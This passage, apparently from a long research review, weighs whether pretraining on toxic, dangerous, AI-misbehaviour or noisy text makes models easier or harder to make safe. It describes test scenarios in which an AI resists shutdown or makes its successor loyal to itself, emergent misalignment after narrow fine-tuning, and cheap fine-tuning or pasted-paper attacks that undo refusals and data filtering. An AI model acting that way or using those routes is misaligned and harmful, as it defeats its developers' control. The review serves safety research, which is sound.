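
Removing every page with a score above 0 made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues then put the removed material back in altered form. They had the language model Llama 3.1 8B rewrite the milder pages to explain the risks, and attack success fell by 10.2 points. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request and gives its reasons, which lowered attack success by another 8.5 points. Finally, they turned those conversations into educational articles about why the requests were wrong.

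The size of the last improvement, from moral education, is uncertain because the first version of the paper gives 23.0% in two charts and 20.0% in the text. The abstract of the version published at the NeurIPS conference doesn't resolve this, because its 8.4% figure describes a model that also learned from tags marking harmful passages and used them to avoid harmful output. The 23.0% figure seems more reliable, since it appears twice. With either figure, moral education made the smallest difference of the three additions, although Maini and colleagues call it the largest gain.

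The first step, a rise from 38.8% to 43.8%, matters most for the inverted U. The paper gives a single figure for each step and doesn't report how much results vary between repeated training runs. Even if we ignore that variation and treat the two sets of answers as independent samples, the five-point gap exceeds two standard errors only if each model was given at least about 775 requests. The rise is suggestive, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the later fall of more than 18 points.

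The experiment is also stronger evidence about how long safety training lasts than about how well it works at first. Immediately after instruction tuning, the model trained on raw data complied with only 1.6% of harmful requests, so it had been easy to make safe. Its safety began to erode when it was trained on the mathematics problems. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports similar erosion in image generators, where fine-tuning on safe images alone raised the rate of unsafe output by about 9 points, even in models pretrained without unsafe images.

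A later test suggests that the benefit of adding rewritten text and refusals depends on the attack. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested SafeLM, the model Maini and colleagues released, by writing the first 20 characters of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. SafeLM complied with 60.9% of requests, compared with 64.2% for a model pretrained on ordinary educational web pages. The comparison is rough because the two models had different post-training and SafeLM had seen six times as much text.

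### Lack of exposure or a narrower corpus?

Maini and colleagues suggest that the safe-only model did worse because it had never seen unsafe patterns and so hadn't learned how to respond to them. Another possibility is that the filter left a smaller and narrower corpus, and that a less knowledgeable model forgets its safety training more easily. Developers would need to keep some harmful material, perhaps in rewritten form, if the first explanation is right, but could replace it with any good text if the second is.

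The published steps can't distinguish between these explanations. The rewritten pages reintroduced harmful subjects, but they also added new text from a synthetic corpus of more than 100 billion tokens. The researchers also didn't run the control that Trhlik and colleagues ran at a much smaller scale, which was to train a model on raw data with an equal amount of harmless text removed.

Some evidence comes from a follow-up by several of the same researchers, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* One of its models, trained only on safe text, answered 6.0% of the questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, while a model that received the rewritten pages and refusals from the start answered 12.7%. The safe-only model was also the least safe of the four base models under ordinary sampling, which fits the idea that a narrow corpus causes the damage.

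But another of the four models received the added material only after 60% of pretraining. It answered 5.8% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, yet it was among the safest. Poor factual knowledge evidently doesn't make a base model unsafe by itself, which counts somewhat against the narrow-corpus explanation. However, the model had also been trained to refuse harmful requests, and this may have compensated for its poor factual knowledge. None of the four trained on raw data, so the follow-up can't confirm the rise from 38.8% to 43.8%.

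The recognition results are clearer evidence that exposure matters. Removing academic papers from the Pile didn't affect recognition, while removing the smaller but more toxic collection of books did. A model that is worse at recognising harmful text probably has less to build on when it learns to refuse harmful requests. Lack of exposure therefore seems the likelier explanation for the higher attack success, but nobody has yet isolated it as the cause.

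With dangerous facts, exposure can have the opposite effect. Li, Tang and colleagues invented a medical world with its own drugs and effects, and trained models with 135 million weights on text about it. They counted a passage as harmful only if it started with an injury and named a drug that would cause it. When they deleted just those passages, the models were still open to attack, giving correct harmful answers 43.2% of the time after harmless fine-tuning, apparently by working backwards from descriptions of side effects. Deleting every mention of a harmful effect brought the rate close to zero.

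That stricter deletion also cut accuracy on permitted questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. Part of this loss was unavoidable, because some permitted questions were about harmful side effects, the subject the researchers had deleted.

The near-zero rate doesn't refute the exposure explanation for toxicity. An attack in this artificial world succeeded only if the model named the right drug, and a model that has never read about harmful effects can't do that, even if it doesn't refuse. A model doesn't need specialist knowledge to insult someone. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes a similar distinction between scientific knowledge and toxicity, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing medical text token by token even made refusal training easier.

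### Why these comparisons can't show a peak

Comparing one filtered corpus with one unfiltered corpus gives only two points on the curve, and showing a peak takes at least three. Maini and colleagues' raw corpus could be before the peak, at it, or past it. If it is past the peak, a lighter filter would do better than either the filter they used or no filter.

Comparing only two mixtures can also hide a peak. If Li, Chen and colleagues had trained only their models with 0% and 25% 4chan text, the MMLU scores of 31.2% and 31.4% would have suggested that the share made no difference to exam performance, even though the model with 20% scored 32.8%. This peak may be noise, but the same comparison would also miss a real one.

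*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* does trace a curve across five filtering thresholds, but for outcomes other than how hard a model is to make safe. Models were best at recognizing toxic text and answering questions when the researchers removed the documents that were least toxic. Neither outcome shows the downturn that an inverted U requires. The 4chan experiment also found no downturn in recognition.

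Joining the studies into one curve would be a mistake because their shares of harmful text aren't comparable. The 0.5 threshold removed 24% of C4, a corpus that Li, Chen and colleagues treated as clean. The version of C4 in the filtering study lacked the word blocklist that its creators originally applied, which explains some of the discrepancy. Perspective also has more chances to flag something offensive in a long web page than in a short forum post.

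### Text about minorities, and what developers do

Toxicity filters also reduce what a model learns about minorities. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* reports that detoxification worsened models' coverage of text about marginalised groups and of text in their dialects. Filters can remove accurate accounts of real abuse, as well as harmless text that a classifier mistakes for abuse. One page that Maini and colleagues rewrote showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. Deleting the page would have removed a record of racist violence, so they turned it into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.

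Text about some groups is scarce even before filtering. In the BabyLM corpus, Trhlik and colleagues found that terms for LGBTQ+ people made up 0.017% of the text and terms for Muslims 0.007%. Wrongly deleting even a few sentences could remove much of a model's training text about such a group. Deleting toxic sentences still reduced stereotyping overall in their experiment, so filtering can both help and harm minorities. Their combined bias score can't show whether every group benefited.

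*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* lists the data filters used for 17 well-known language models, from BERT to the first LLaMA. Only four of the models, T5, LaMDA, Chinchilla and BLOOM, were trained on data filtered for toxicity.

Meta explained why it had filtered Llama 2's pretraining data only lightly in the 2023 paper introducing the model, two years before the 4chan experiment. It wanted the model to remain useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and to avoid accidentally erasing demographic groups from the data. Citing earlier research, it also argued that safety training would generalise better, and need fewer examples, if the base model had seen unfiltered text. This is close to the claim that removing all harmful text hurts. Meta warned that developers should deploy the models only after substantial safety tuning.

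Newer models don't all follow that approach. Li, Tang and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 as models whose developers filtered undesirable content before training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam's developers removed sexually explicit and similar material and sensitive personal information from all their pretraining data. They did most other safety work after pretraining, by training a second model on safety data and merging what it had learned into the main one. For future models, they plan to add filters for specific kinds of harm.

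## Does the pattern hold for dangerous knowledge and for stories of misbehaving AI?

The benefit of harmful pretraining text doesn't seem to extend to dangerous knowledge. A developer who wants a model not to explain how to make a virus more infectious does better to remove the relevant text, and in one experiment removing a whole subject made refusal training work better. Results for text about misbehaving AI systems are mixed. One model trained on extra documents of this kind throughout pretraining behaved better after post-training than a model trained without them, but two others given such documents only near the end of pretraining behaved worse. Only one of these experiments, which used tiny models and an artificial language, compared enough different shares of the text being studied, on a suitable measure, to reveal a peak. It found none among the high shares it tested.

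### Removing medicine from the training data

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous science, because the models they could train were too small to show any real ability with weapons. They wanted models that knew biology but not medicine, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

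The study compared three kinds of filtering. Document filtering deletes every page that a classifier judges to be medical. Loss masking leaves individual medical tokens on the page but doesn't train the model to predict them. Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it.

Token removal was by far the most thorough method. The 1.8B model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, while their scores in subjects outside medicine and biology changed little.

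The researchers then tried to teach the chat-trained 1.8B models to refuse only medical questions. The training examples paired common health searches with one-sentence refusals, and general instructions with ordinary answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the models' replies to new medical and general questions were refusals.

The model with medical tokens removed refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering did worst, because it refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

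Here the model that had seen the least medical text was the easiest to treat, whereas in the 4chan experiment the model that had seen no 4chan text was the hardest. The researchers repeated the refusal training with three random seeds, so chance variation in that training probably doesn't explain the doubling. The repeats don't measure how much separately pretrained models would differ.

### Unfamiliar words and familiar ones

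Rathi and Radford don't think their result contradicts the work on toxicity. To refuse medical questions after token removal, a model has to distinguish material that was in its training data from material that wasn't, which it can do without understanding medicine. Recognising toxicity is harder because toxic text is mostly made of ordinary words. A model trained on clean text has processed the word "vermin" many times in pages about rats, so the word is already familiar when it appears in a post about immigrants.

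Two tests with probes fit this explanation. Probes trained on the filtered models' activations were only slightly worse than probes on the unfiltered model at separating medical from non-medical tokens, and the gap was smaller for larger models. But the probes on the filtered models were clearly worse at separating text on two topics within medicine, neurology and infectious disease.

A developer who wanted such a model to answer questions about migraine but refuse questions about anthrax would find the two hard to separate, because both belong to the same subject, which is unfamiliar to the model. The doubled refusal rate is useful only if the developer is willing to refuse all questions on that subject.

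The result for loss masking also fits. Medical words appeared as context in that model's pretraining data, so they weren't new to it, and it gained nothing in refusal training. The result for document filtering is harder to explain. The filtered model did worse than both the unfiltered model and the one with tokens removed. If unfamiliarity were all that mattered, it should have fallen between them, because filtering removed much of the medical text.

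These results may mean that a model can learn where to refuse either by knowing a subject well or by not knowing it at all, and that patchy knowledge is the worst starting point. Controllability would then be lowest at intermediate levels of knowledge, the opposite of an inverted U. Three models are too few to establish such a curve, and these three differ in filtering method as well as in how much medicine they learned. But they do show that a result about insults doesn't automatically apply to a body of facts.

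### What filtering protects

Developers filter dangerous knowledge mainly to protect open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that keeps its weights private can screen requests and replies, but nobody can make people run those screens on a copy they've downloaded. A short round of fine-tuning also usually undoes refusal training. If the model never learned the dangerous facts, an attacker has to teach it those facts.

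*Deep Ignorance* tests this on models with 6.9 billion weights. The researchers removed text related to biological weapons, using a keyword list that matched 8.42% of the pretraining documents. They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions on topics close to bioweapons work but harmless in themselves. The filtered models did much worse on these questions and no worse on general ones. The filtering also remained effective through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best post-training defences could withstand.

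Fine-tuning on harmless text didn't restore the missing knowledge either. After training on Wikipedia articles, the filtered models scored as they had before. By contrast, the refusals of Maini and colleagues' models wore away when they were fine-tuned on school mathematics. Later training can weaken a model's tendency to refuse, but the filtered models couldn't relearn most of the removed facts from Wikipedia because it doesn't contain them.

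*Deep Ignorance* also comes close to testing controllability. The researchers applied circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the internal activations that harmful text produces, to both filtered and unfiltered models. If a model needed to have read about bioweapons before an intervention could work on it, circuit breaking should have failed on the filtered models. Instead, it made them harder to attack. Filtered models could still answer dangerous questions when someone pasted the relevant paper into the prompt, but circuit breaking mostly prevented this. No defence stopped an attack that combined fine-tuning with pasted papers.

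Adding altered text back into the training data had helped Maini and colleagues, but here it gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers so that the facts were wrong, and added the rewritten papers late in training. This often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models better at guessing multiple-choice answers.

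To reconcile these findings with the 4chan experiment, *Deep Ignorance* distinguishes propensities from knowledge. A propensity is a tendency, such as being rude or going along with a harmful request, that a model can show without knowing anything precise. Exposure may help developers control such tendencies. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, and a model that hasn't read them can't easily produce it. The distinction fits both sets of results, but the researchers drew it after seeing them, and nobody has yet tested it by comparing insults and dangerous facts in the same experiment.

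In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues measured how much protection filtering provides. Protein language models learn to predict missing amino acids in a protein much as text models predict words, and someone could misuse them to design viruses. The researchers pretrained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. Their filters ranged from one that removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the database entries) to one that removed all viral proteins and close relatives (4.8%).

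The filters worked as intended. When models grew to 3 billion weights, those trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as unfiltered models at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. The damage was mostly limited to the virus families that the researchers had removed, but it was uneven. In the largest model, about three-quarters of the loss in basic prediction came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV.

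Fine-tuning on the missing proteins brought the 3B model level with its unfiltered counterpart for $47 to $79 of computing. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text. Most of the protein sequences are public, but for bioweapons, getting suitable text may be the main obstacle. The questions and documents that *Deep Ignorance* used in its attacks cost their creators more than $200,000 to assemble.

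So filtering dangerous knowledge gives real but limited protection, because an attacker with the right data can get past it. That is a reason to add other defences, but not to leave a moderate amount of dangerous text in the training data. An unfiltered model already has the knowledge, so the attacker wouldn't need to spend even the $100. The protein study provides no evidence about refusals, since a protein model has no conversations in which to refuse.

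### Stories about misbehaving AI

Text about AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down contains few dangerous facts. The worry is that a model told to act as an AI assistant will base its behaviour on the systems in such text. Researchers call this behaviour misaligned, meaning that it goes against what the system's developers intend. Misalignment is a propensity, so if *Deep Ignorance* is right, exposure to such text might help reduce it.

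*Alignment Pretraining* compares four 6.9B-parameter models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same kind of text after keyword filtering removed most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The documents were written as news articles, research papers, film plots, science fiction and other formats.

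To test the models, the researchers wrote 4,174 questions that each described a situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether an effect carries over to new situations.

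All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices, so lower is better. The "late" rows are for models trained on the bad-behaviour documents only in the last 9% of base training or in a short extra stage after it.

| Pretraining text | Base model, matched questions | After post-training, matched questions | After post-training, new questions |
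|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% | 29% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 31% | 25% |
| Bad-behaviour documents throughout | 51% | 27% | 19% |
| Bad-behaviour documents late (last 9%) | 67% | 45% | 38% |
| Bad-behaviour documents late (extra stage) | 74% | 46% | 39% |
| Good-behaviour documents throughout | 9% | 13% | 10% |

The third row resembles the 4chan result. The model trained with extra bad-behaviour documents was the most misaligned of the four main base models, yet after identical post-training it made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text (27% against 35%). The researchers connect this to the work of Li, Chen and colleagues, and suggest that early exposure to undesirable behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

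The difference held under all four system prompts and on both sets of questions. Under a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates on the matched questions were 21% and 34%. Each rate is an average over eight variations of the prompt, with a standard error of about one or two points, so the wording of the questions probably doesn't explain the gap. But the researchers trained each model only once, at a cost of about $35,000, so all of these comparisons use the same two models.

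With two options per question, a model that guessed would choose the misaligned one half the time, so the base models with rates of 45% and 51% showed little preference either way. Early in the last stage of base training, the rate of misaligned choices dropped sharply for the model that read bad-behaviour documents throughout, although the share of those documents hadn't changed. The researchers looked for a mistake in their set-up that would explain the drop and found no obvious one. The cause of the drop may also have contributed to the model's good result later.

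The improvement, if real, may have a cause other than exposure to bad behaviour. The synthetic documents explained why the AI had rejected the other option, so even the "bad" ones discussed the good choice. The synthetic documents also gave the model a lot of practice with dilemmas like those in the test. Familiarity with particular scenarios can't fully explain the improvement, because the model also did better on the textbook questions, but those questions concern the same broad risks.

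The second row doesn't fit well with the inverted U. After post-training, the model trained without discussion of AI still did slightly better than the model trained on ordinary text, 31% against 35%, so removing that discussion didn't make the model harder to align. If the first three models in the table lie on one scale, from the least text about misbehaving AI to the most, then the middle model is the worst of the three after post-training on both sets of questions and under every system prompt, whereas an inverted U predicts that it will be the best.

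They probably don't lie on one scale, though, so it is safer to treat them as two separate comparisons. The keyword filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and removed neutral and technical writing about AI as well as stories of misbehaving AI. The synthetic documents were far more concentrated than anything on the web. Removing ordinary discussion of AI helped a little, and adding many targeted examples throughout training helped somewhat more.

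Examples of good AI behavior helped most. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AI systems made misaligned choices 13% of the time after post-training, half the rate of the model trained on documents about badly behaved ones. Many of the documents about well-behaved systems described an AI that considered a misaligned action and decided against it, so they also included the bad option but made the right response clear. Maini and colleagues got a similar benefit by turning harmful pages into refusals. In a side experiment, the researchers rewrote public-domain fiction such as *Huckleberry Finn* to include a kind AI companion, which helped far less than documents about specific high-stakes choices.

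Filtering adds little for a developer who already has the good documents. With both, the rate after post-training was 16% without a system prompt and 7% with the helpful, honest and harmless one, compared with 13% and 9% for good documents alone. Adding the good documents throughout training lowered the average score on seven ability tests by about four points, and adding them only late in training lowered it by about two.

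### When the stories arrive

The benefit of bad-behaviour documents is fragile, as the late rows of the table show. Both late models remained more misaligned after post-training than the model that had seen none of those documents. Their misaligned choices fell by 23 and 28 points, about as much as the 24-point fall for the model that saw the documents throughout. All three models therefore responded well to post-training if judged by the size of the drop, but only the model that saw the documents throughout did well on the misalignment that remained.

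The models differed in dose as well as timing. The model that got the documents throughout training was trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of them, while each late model got about 500 million, less than 0.1% of its training data. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effects of timing and dose. But the late base models were much more misaligned, and a smaller dose seems unlikely to explain that, which suggests that recent text has more influence. Other studies of timing vary the schedule more systematically.

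The differences also lasted. When the researchers fine-tuned the finished models further on more than 700 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions, each model's rate of misaligned choices stayed close to its previous level. A developer who let documents depicting bad behaviour into the last part of base training could not count on later routine training to undo their effect.

### How far bad behaviour spreads

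A model can also pass every test after post-training and go wrong later. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, starts behaving badly on unrelated subjects. In *Alignment Pretraining*, early exposure to bad behaviour didn't protect models against this. After fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four main models became broadly misaligned, and none resisted consistently better than the others.

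That experiment compared models trained on very different kinds of text. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) varied the share of a single undesired behaviour in small steps, which was practical because they used tiny models and an artificial language. The language consists of sequences of meaningless symbols that stand for ideas. Each prompt asks for one of twelve tasks. Each task has two valid answers, and the researchers label one aligned and the other misaligned. In the easiest task, the aligned answer is the last idea in the sequence and the misaligned answer is the first. In the hardest, the aligned answer lists all the ideas from one hidden group, and the misaligned answer lists those from the other group.

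They pretrained four models the size of the smallest GPT-2, with misaligned answers making up 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% or 100% of the pretraining examples. They then fine-tuned every model to give aligned answers everywhere. After that, they trained each one for eight steps on misaligned answers, on a single task in a single subject area, and counted misaligned answers everywhere else.

When the eight steps used the easiest task, the pretraining share made almost no difference, and the rate elsewhere stayed between 15% and 18%. With the hardest task, the rate elsewhere rose from about 7% in the model pretrained at 32.5% to about 15% in the model pretrained at 100%. The researchers also divided each rate by the rate on the corrupted task, in case the corruption had affected that task more in some models, and this ratio rose from 20% to 37%.

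These rates appear to include any misaligned answers that remained after the earlier alignment stage, and more might remain in a model pretrained only on such text. That probably doesn't explain the rise, because both tests started from the same four aligned models and leftover answers would have raised the easy task's rates too. Chance is harder to rule out, because there was only one model at each share.

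For hard tasks, more early exposure seems to make alignment easier to undo. This fits the right-hand side of an inverted U, where extra harmful text does damage, but it fits equally well with the simpler idea that such text does damage at every share. The lowest share Askin and colleagues tried is more than three times the 10% that worked best for 4chan text under steering, so any benefit from a small dose would lie outside the range they tested. Neither of the two answers in their artificial language is bad in any ordinary sense, so the experiment also leaves out whatever is particular to insults or scheming AI.

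### Which studies could have shown a peak?

To show a peak, a study must measure controllability at three or more shares of one kind of text. The table shows how close each study comes to meeting this requirement.

| Study | Levels of exposure | Outcome measured at those levels |
|---|---|---|
| *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* | A range of filters removing 3% to 50% of tokens | Loss on medical and biology text |
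| *Deep Ignorance* | No filter and two filters | Dangerous knowledge, with and without attacks |
| Maiwald and colleagues | No filter and four filters, up to 650 million weights | Ability to predict viral proteins |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | AI discussion removed, ordinary, or ordinary plus about 1% | Misaligned choices before and after post-training |
| Askin and colleagues | 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% and 100% | Spread of misaligned answers after alignment |

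The two studies with the most finely graded filters measured the models' knowledge, not how well they responded to safety training. As expected, knowledge declined steadily as the filters widened. In the protein models with 650 million weights, the widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest and did about 1.6 times as much damage to the prediction of viral proteins. This decline is little evidence of how filtering affects refusals, which in the medical experiment got worse under document filtering and better under token removal.

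*Alignment Pretraining* measured the right outcome but tested only one added dose of bad-behaviour documents spread through training. At $35,000 a model, running six doses twice each would cost about $420,000, which helps explain why nobody has done it. Askin and colleagues tested four shares and measured an outcome that depends on safety training. Of these experiments, only theirs could have revealed a peak in something like controllability. They found none between 32.5% and 100%, but there could still be one at the low shares where the 4chan curve turned.

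For medical text, Rathi and Radford have already pretrained a series of 521-million-parameter models for their range of filters. Putting those models through refusal training would give the missing curve without any new pretraining.

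## Does low-quality or corrupted text show the same curve?

The clearest peak outside the 4chan experiment comes from images rather than text. Image generators trained with a few wrong labels or captions make better pictures than generators trained with none, but the advantage shrinks as the errors increase. Filtering web pages for quality gives a weaker peak, whose position depends on model size and training length. In the most careful test of random noise, there is no peak, and models get worse as the share of noise rises.

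"Low quality" can mean three things. The first is web pages that quality classifiers score poorly, such as adverts, directory listings and broken fragments, most of which still contain some real language. The second is random noise, which contains no real language and simulates the gibberish that decoding errors leave in a corpus. The third is labels and captions that are well formed but paired with the wrong image.

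Almost all of these studies measure ability, such as how well a model predicts clean text or answers questions, and none includes an attempt to make the finished model safe. A peak in ability therefore resembles the inverted U in controllability but doesn't confirm it, because one can change without the other. In the 4chan experiment, for example, exam scores barely changed between 0% and 10% toxic text, while toxicity after DPO fell by more than half on RealToxicityPrompts.

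### How hard to filter for quality

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* tested quality filters as well as toxicity filters. The researchers used a classifier developed for two Google models, PaLM and GLaM, which scores a page by how closely it resembles Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. The table shows changes relative to the model trained on unfiltered C4.

| Pages removed from C4 | Change in average question-answering score |
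|---|---|
| None | 0.0 |
| Worst 9% | +2.5 |
| Worst 16% | +1.0 |
| Worst 27% | +1.2 |
| Worst 54% | +0.7 |
| Best 27% | −3.1 |

Removing a little of the worst text worked better than removing none or a lot, so the scores form an inverted U when plotted against the amount of poor text left in the corpus. However, the peak depends on a single setting. Removing the worst 9% raised the score on academic questions to 6.4 points above the baseline, while removing the worst 16% left it 0.3 points below. Removing another 7% of the corpus is unlikely to have lowered the score that much, and the published scores don't show how much repeated runs would vary.

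The best threshold also depended on the outcome. Scores on questions about books fell by 2.2 to 6.7 points under every filter, but toxicity recognition was still improving when the filter had removed more than half of the corpus.

Removing either the lowest-quality or the highest-quality text made the models generate more toxic text. If toxicity rose or fell steadily with quality, one of these filters should have reduced it. The researchers found little difference in profanity or sexual content between high-scoring and low-scoring pages, and concluded that a single quality score can't explain the result. Filtering for quality to make a model more capable may therefore also make the base model more toxic.

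Later research suggests that the best filter keeps a larger share of the text as training runs grow. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks web pages by how well they match a set of test tasks and estimates what percentage of them to keep. For RefinedWeb, a corpus that had already been through basic cleaning, the best percentage was 0.006 × C^0.14, where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training (FLOPs). At 10^23 FLOPs, that is the top 10%. For Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus, the exponent was 0.25, and the best percentage with the same amount of computing was the top 30%. A hundredfold increase in computing would nearly double the percentage to keep from RefinedWeb and triple it for Nemotron-CC.

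These formulas reach 100% at about 10^30 FLOPs for RefinedWeb and 10^25 for Nemotron-CC when extrapolated far beyond the data. Neither figure is reliable, but the gap between them shows how much the right amount of filtering depends on the starting text.

### When good text runs out

One reason to loosen a filter is that strict filtering leaves too little text for a long training run, so the model trains on the same pages repeatedly. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) tested whether this matters by comparing ten passes through the top-scoring 10% of RefinedWeb with a single pass through all of it.

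Ten passes through the better text outperformed the larger, more loosely filtered corpus at several computing budgets, but only after the researchers strengthened weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages memorisation. In models with 12.6 billion weights, doubling the penalty raised the average score after ten passes from 0.489 to 0.523. A single pass through fresh text of the same quality still did better, scoring 0.550. Fang and colleagues conclude that filtering remains worthwhile as models grow, but warn that the larger corpus will probably work better when text is much scarcer than computing power.

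Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied that situation directly in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They drew samples from Common Crawl, the public web archive that C4 and RefinedWeb come from, and trained models on either a whole sample or the text that passed one of five filters. The loosest filter kept half of the text and the strictest kept 2.1%. They measured the models' loss on three curated corpora, including C4.

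With a sample of 670 million tokens, training on the unfiltered text gave the worst results when compute was low and the best when it was high. After enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did better when trained on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions. A model with 15 million parameters still did better when trained on four of the five filtered versions, even with 100 billion training tokens.

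This experiment doesn't show that spam helps large models, because it compares new text of mixed quality with good text repeated many times. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which a run of 10 billion tokens would repeat roughly 700 times. The English-language filter alone removed 72% of the tokens, so much of the text treated as low-quality was probably ordinary writing in other languages.

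For a full-sized corpus, the switch would also take far more compute than any current training run. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would start to beat training on the RefinedWeb version at about 10^30 FLOPs, some 2,000 times the compute of the largest pretraining run they cite. They expect filtering to remain important wherever computing power is the bottleneck. They did no post-training, so their results don't show whether a model trained on unfiltered text is harder to make safe.

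### Random noise

Random noise is a useful comparison because it contains nothing to learn. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models on web text containing 0%, 1%, 5% or 20% random tokens. Loss on clean text rose by 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise.

Their explanation starts from the assumption that noise never looks like real text, so a model can always tell which of the two it is reading. Let c be the probability that a model trained on clean text gives to the correct next token in clean text, and n the probability it gives to the next token in noise. Training on a mixture can raise n, but only at the expense of c. If the model gives up a small amount ε on clean text, it gains only ε/k on noise. Here k is large, because the noise is spread over about 50,000 possible tokens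 and the model can't tell which will come next. For a small change, this trade lowers the total loss only if the share of noise, p, satisfies

p > kn / (c + kn).

Below that share, the best model for the mixture is also the best model for clean text. If kn equaled c, for example, noise could make up half of the mixture before it changed the best model. Above that share, the damage grows, but it stays small when k is large.

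Ru and colleagues tested this account by drawing 5% noise from a narrow range of tokens, which makes the noise easier to predict. As they expected, it raised loss on clean text less than ordinary noise did. But probes on this model's activations were on average 1.4 points less accurate than probes on the clean model's. The difference disappeared when small neural networks replaced the probes, so the harm may have been that the information was harder for a simple classifier to use.

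The argument explains why noise does little harm, but not why it would help. It implies that performance stays flat and then declines as noise increases, which isn't an inverted U.

Ru and colleagues did find that models trained with noise predicted text from Wikipedia and arXiv, a repository of scientific papers, better than the clean model did. They suggest that noise made the models more robust to unfamiliar text, but say the result needs further investigation. Average probe accuracy on four text-classification tests was 71.16%, 71.28%, 71.13% and 71.26% as the share of noise rose from 0% to 20%. The model trained with 1% noise scored highest, but its lead was much smaller than the variation reported for the individual tests.

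Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*. They replaced a share of C4 with random tokens and trained three 160-million-parameter models at each setting. The table shows the average loss on clean C4 text, where lower is better.

| Share of random tokens | Loss after 10,000 steps | Loss after 20,000 steps |
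|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.627 | 3.506 |
| 10% | 3.659 | 3.529 |
| 30% | 3.719 | 3.582 |
| 50% | 3.818 | 3.656 |

The loss rises at every step, and each rise is at least five times the standard deviation between repeated runs. Few other results in this literature are as reliable. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models with a billion weights show the same pattern at 0%, 5%, 10% and 15% noise. There could still be a peak in performance between 0% and 5%, where these experiments have no data.

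Much of the damage probably came from having less clean text rather than from the noise itself. A model trained for 20,000 steps on half noise processed about as much clean text as one trained for 10,000 steps on clean text alone, and their losses were close, at 3.656 and 3.627. After equal numbers of steps, the gap was more than five times as large. The comparison between the 20,000-step and 10,000-step runs is rough because they used different learning rate schedules.

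Guo and colleagues mainly wanted a way to protect models from noise. A short warm-up on synthetic sequences lowered loss at every setting, but loss still rose steadily with the share of noise.

Noise may cause a more serious problem in larger models. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, added random noise to clean data for models with 480 million to 5.2 billion weights. In some runs the training loss diverged, shooting up instead of continuing to fall. How often this happened depended on the type and amount of noise and on model size. Ru and colleagues saw no divergence at 20% noise, but their main models were much smaller.

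### Shuffled words

Mohri and colleagues also tested text that was badly damaged but not random. They took additional web pages, shuffled the words on each page, and added the results to their 670-million-token sample, using up to eight times as much shuffled text as normal text.

The shuffled pages harmed the smallest model at every dose. After about 11 billion tokens of training, a model with 330 million weights began to do better with shuffled pages than without them, at every dose except the largest. Shuffling the words in "The capital of France is Paris" still leaves "France" near "Paris", so a large enough model can learn that the two are related.

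The benefit disappeared for the first word of a document. At that point a model has no context to show whether the following words are in order, so the assumption behind Ru and colleagues' argument fails. That assumption probably fails more often for ordinary low-quality text, since an advert can begin just like an article.

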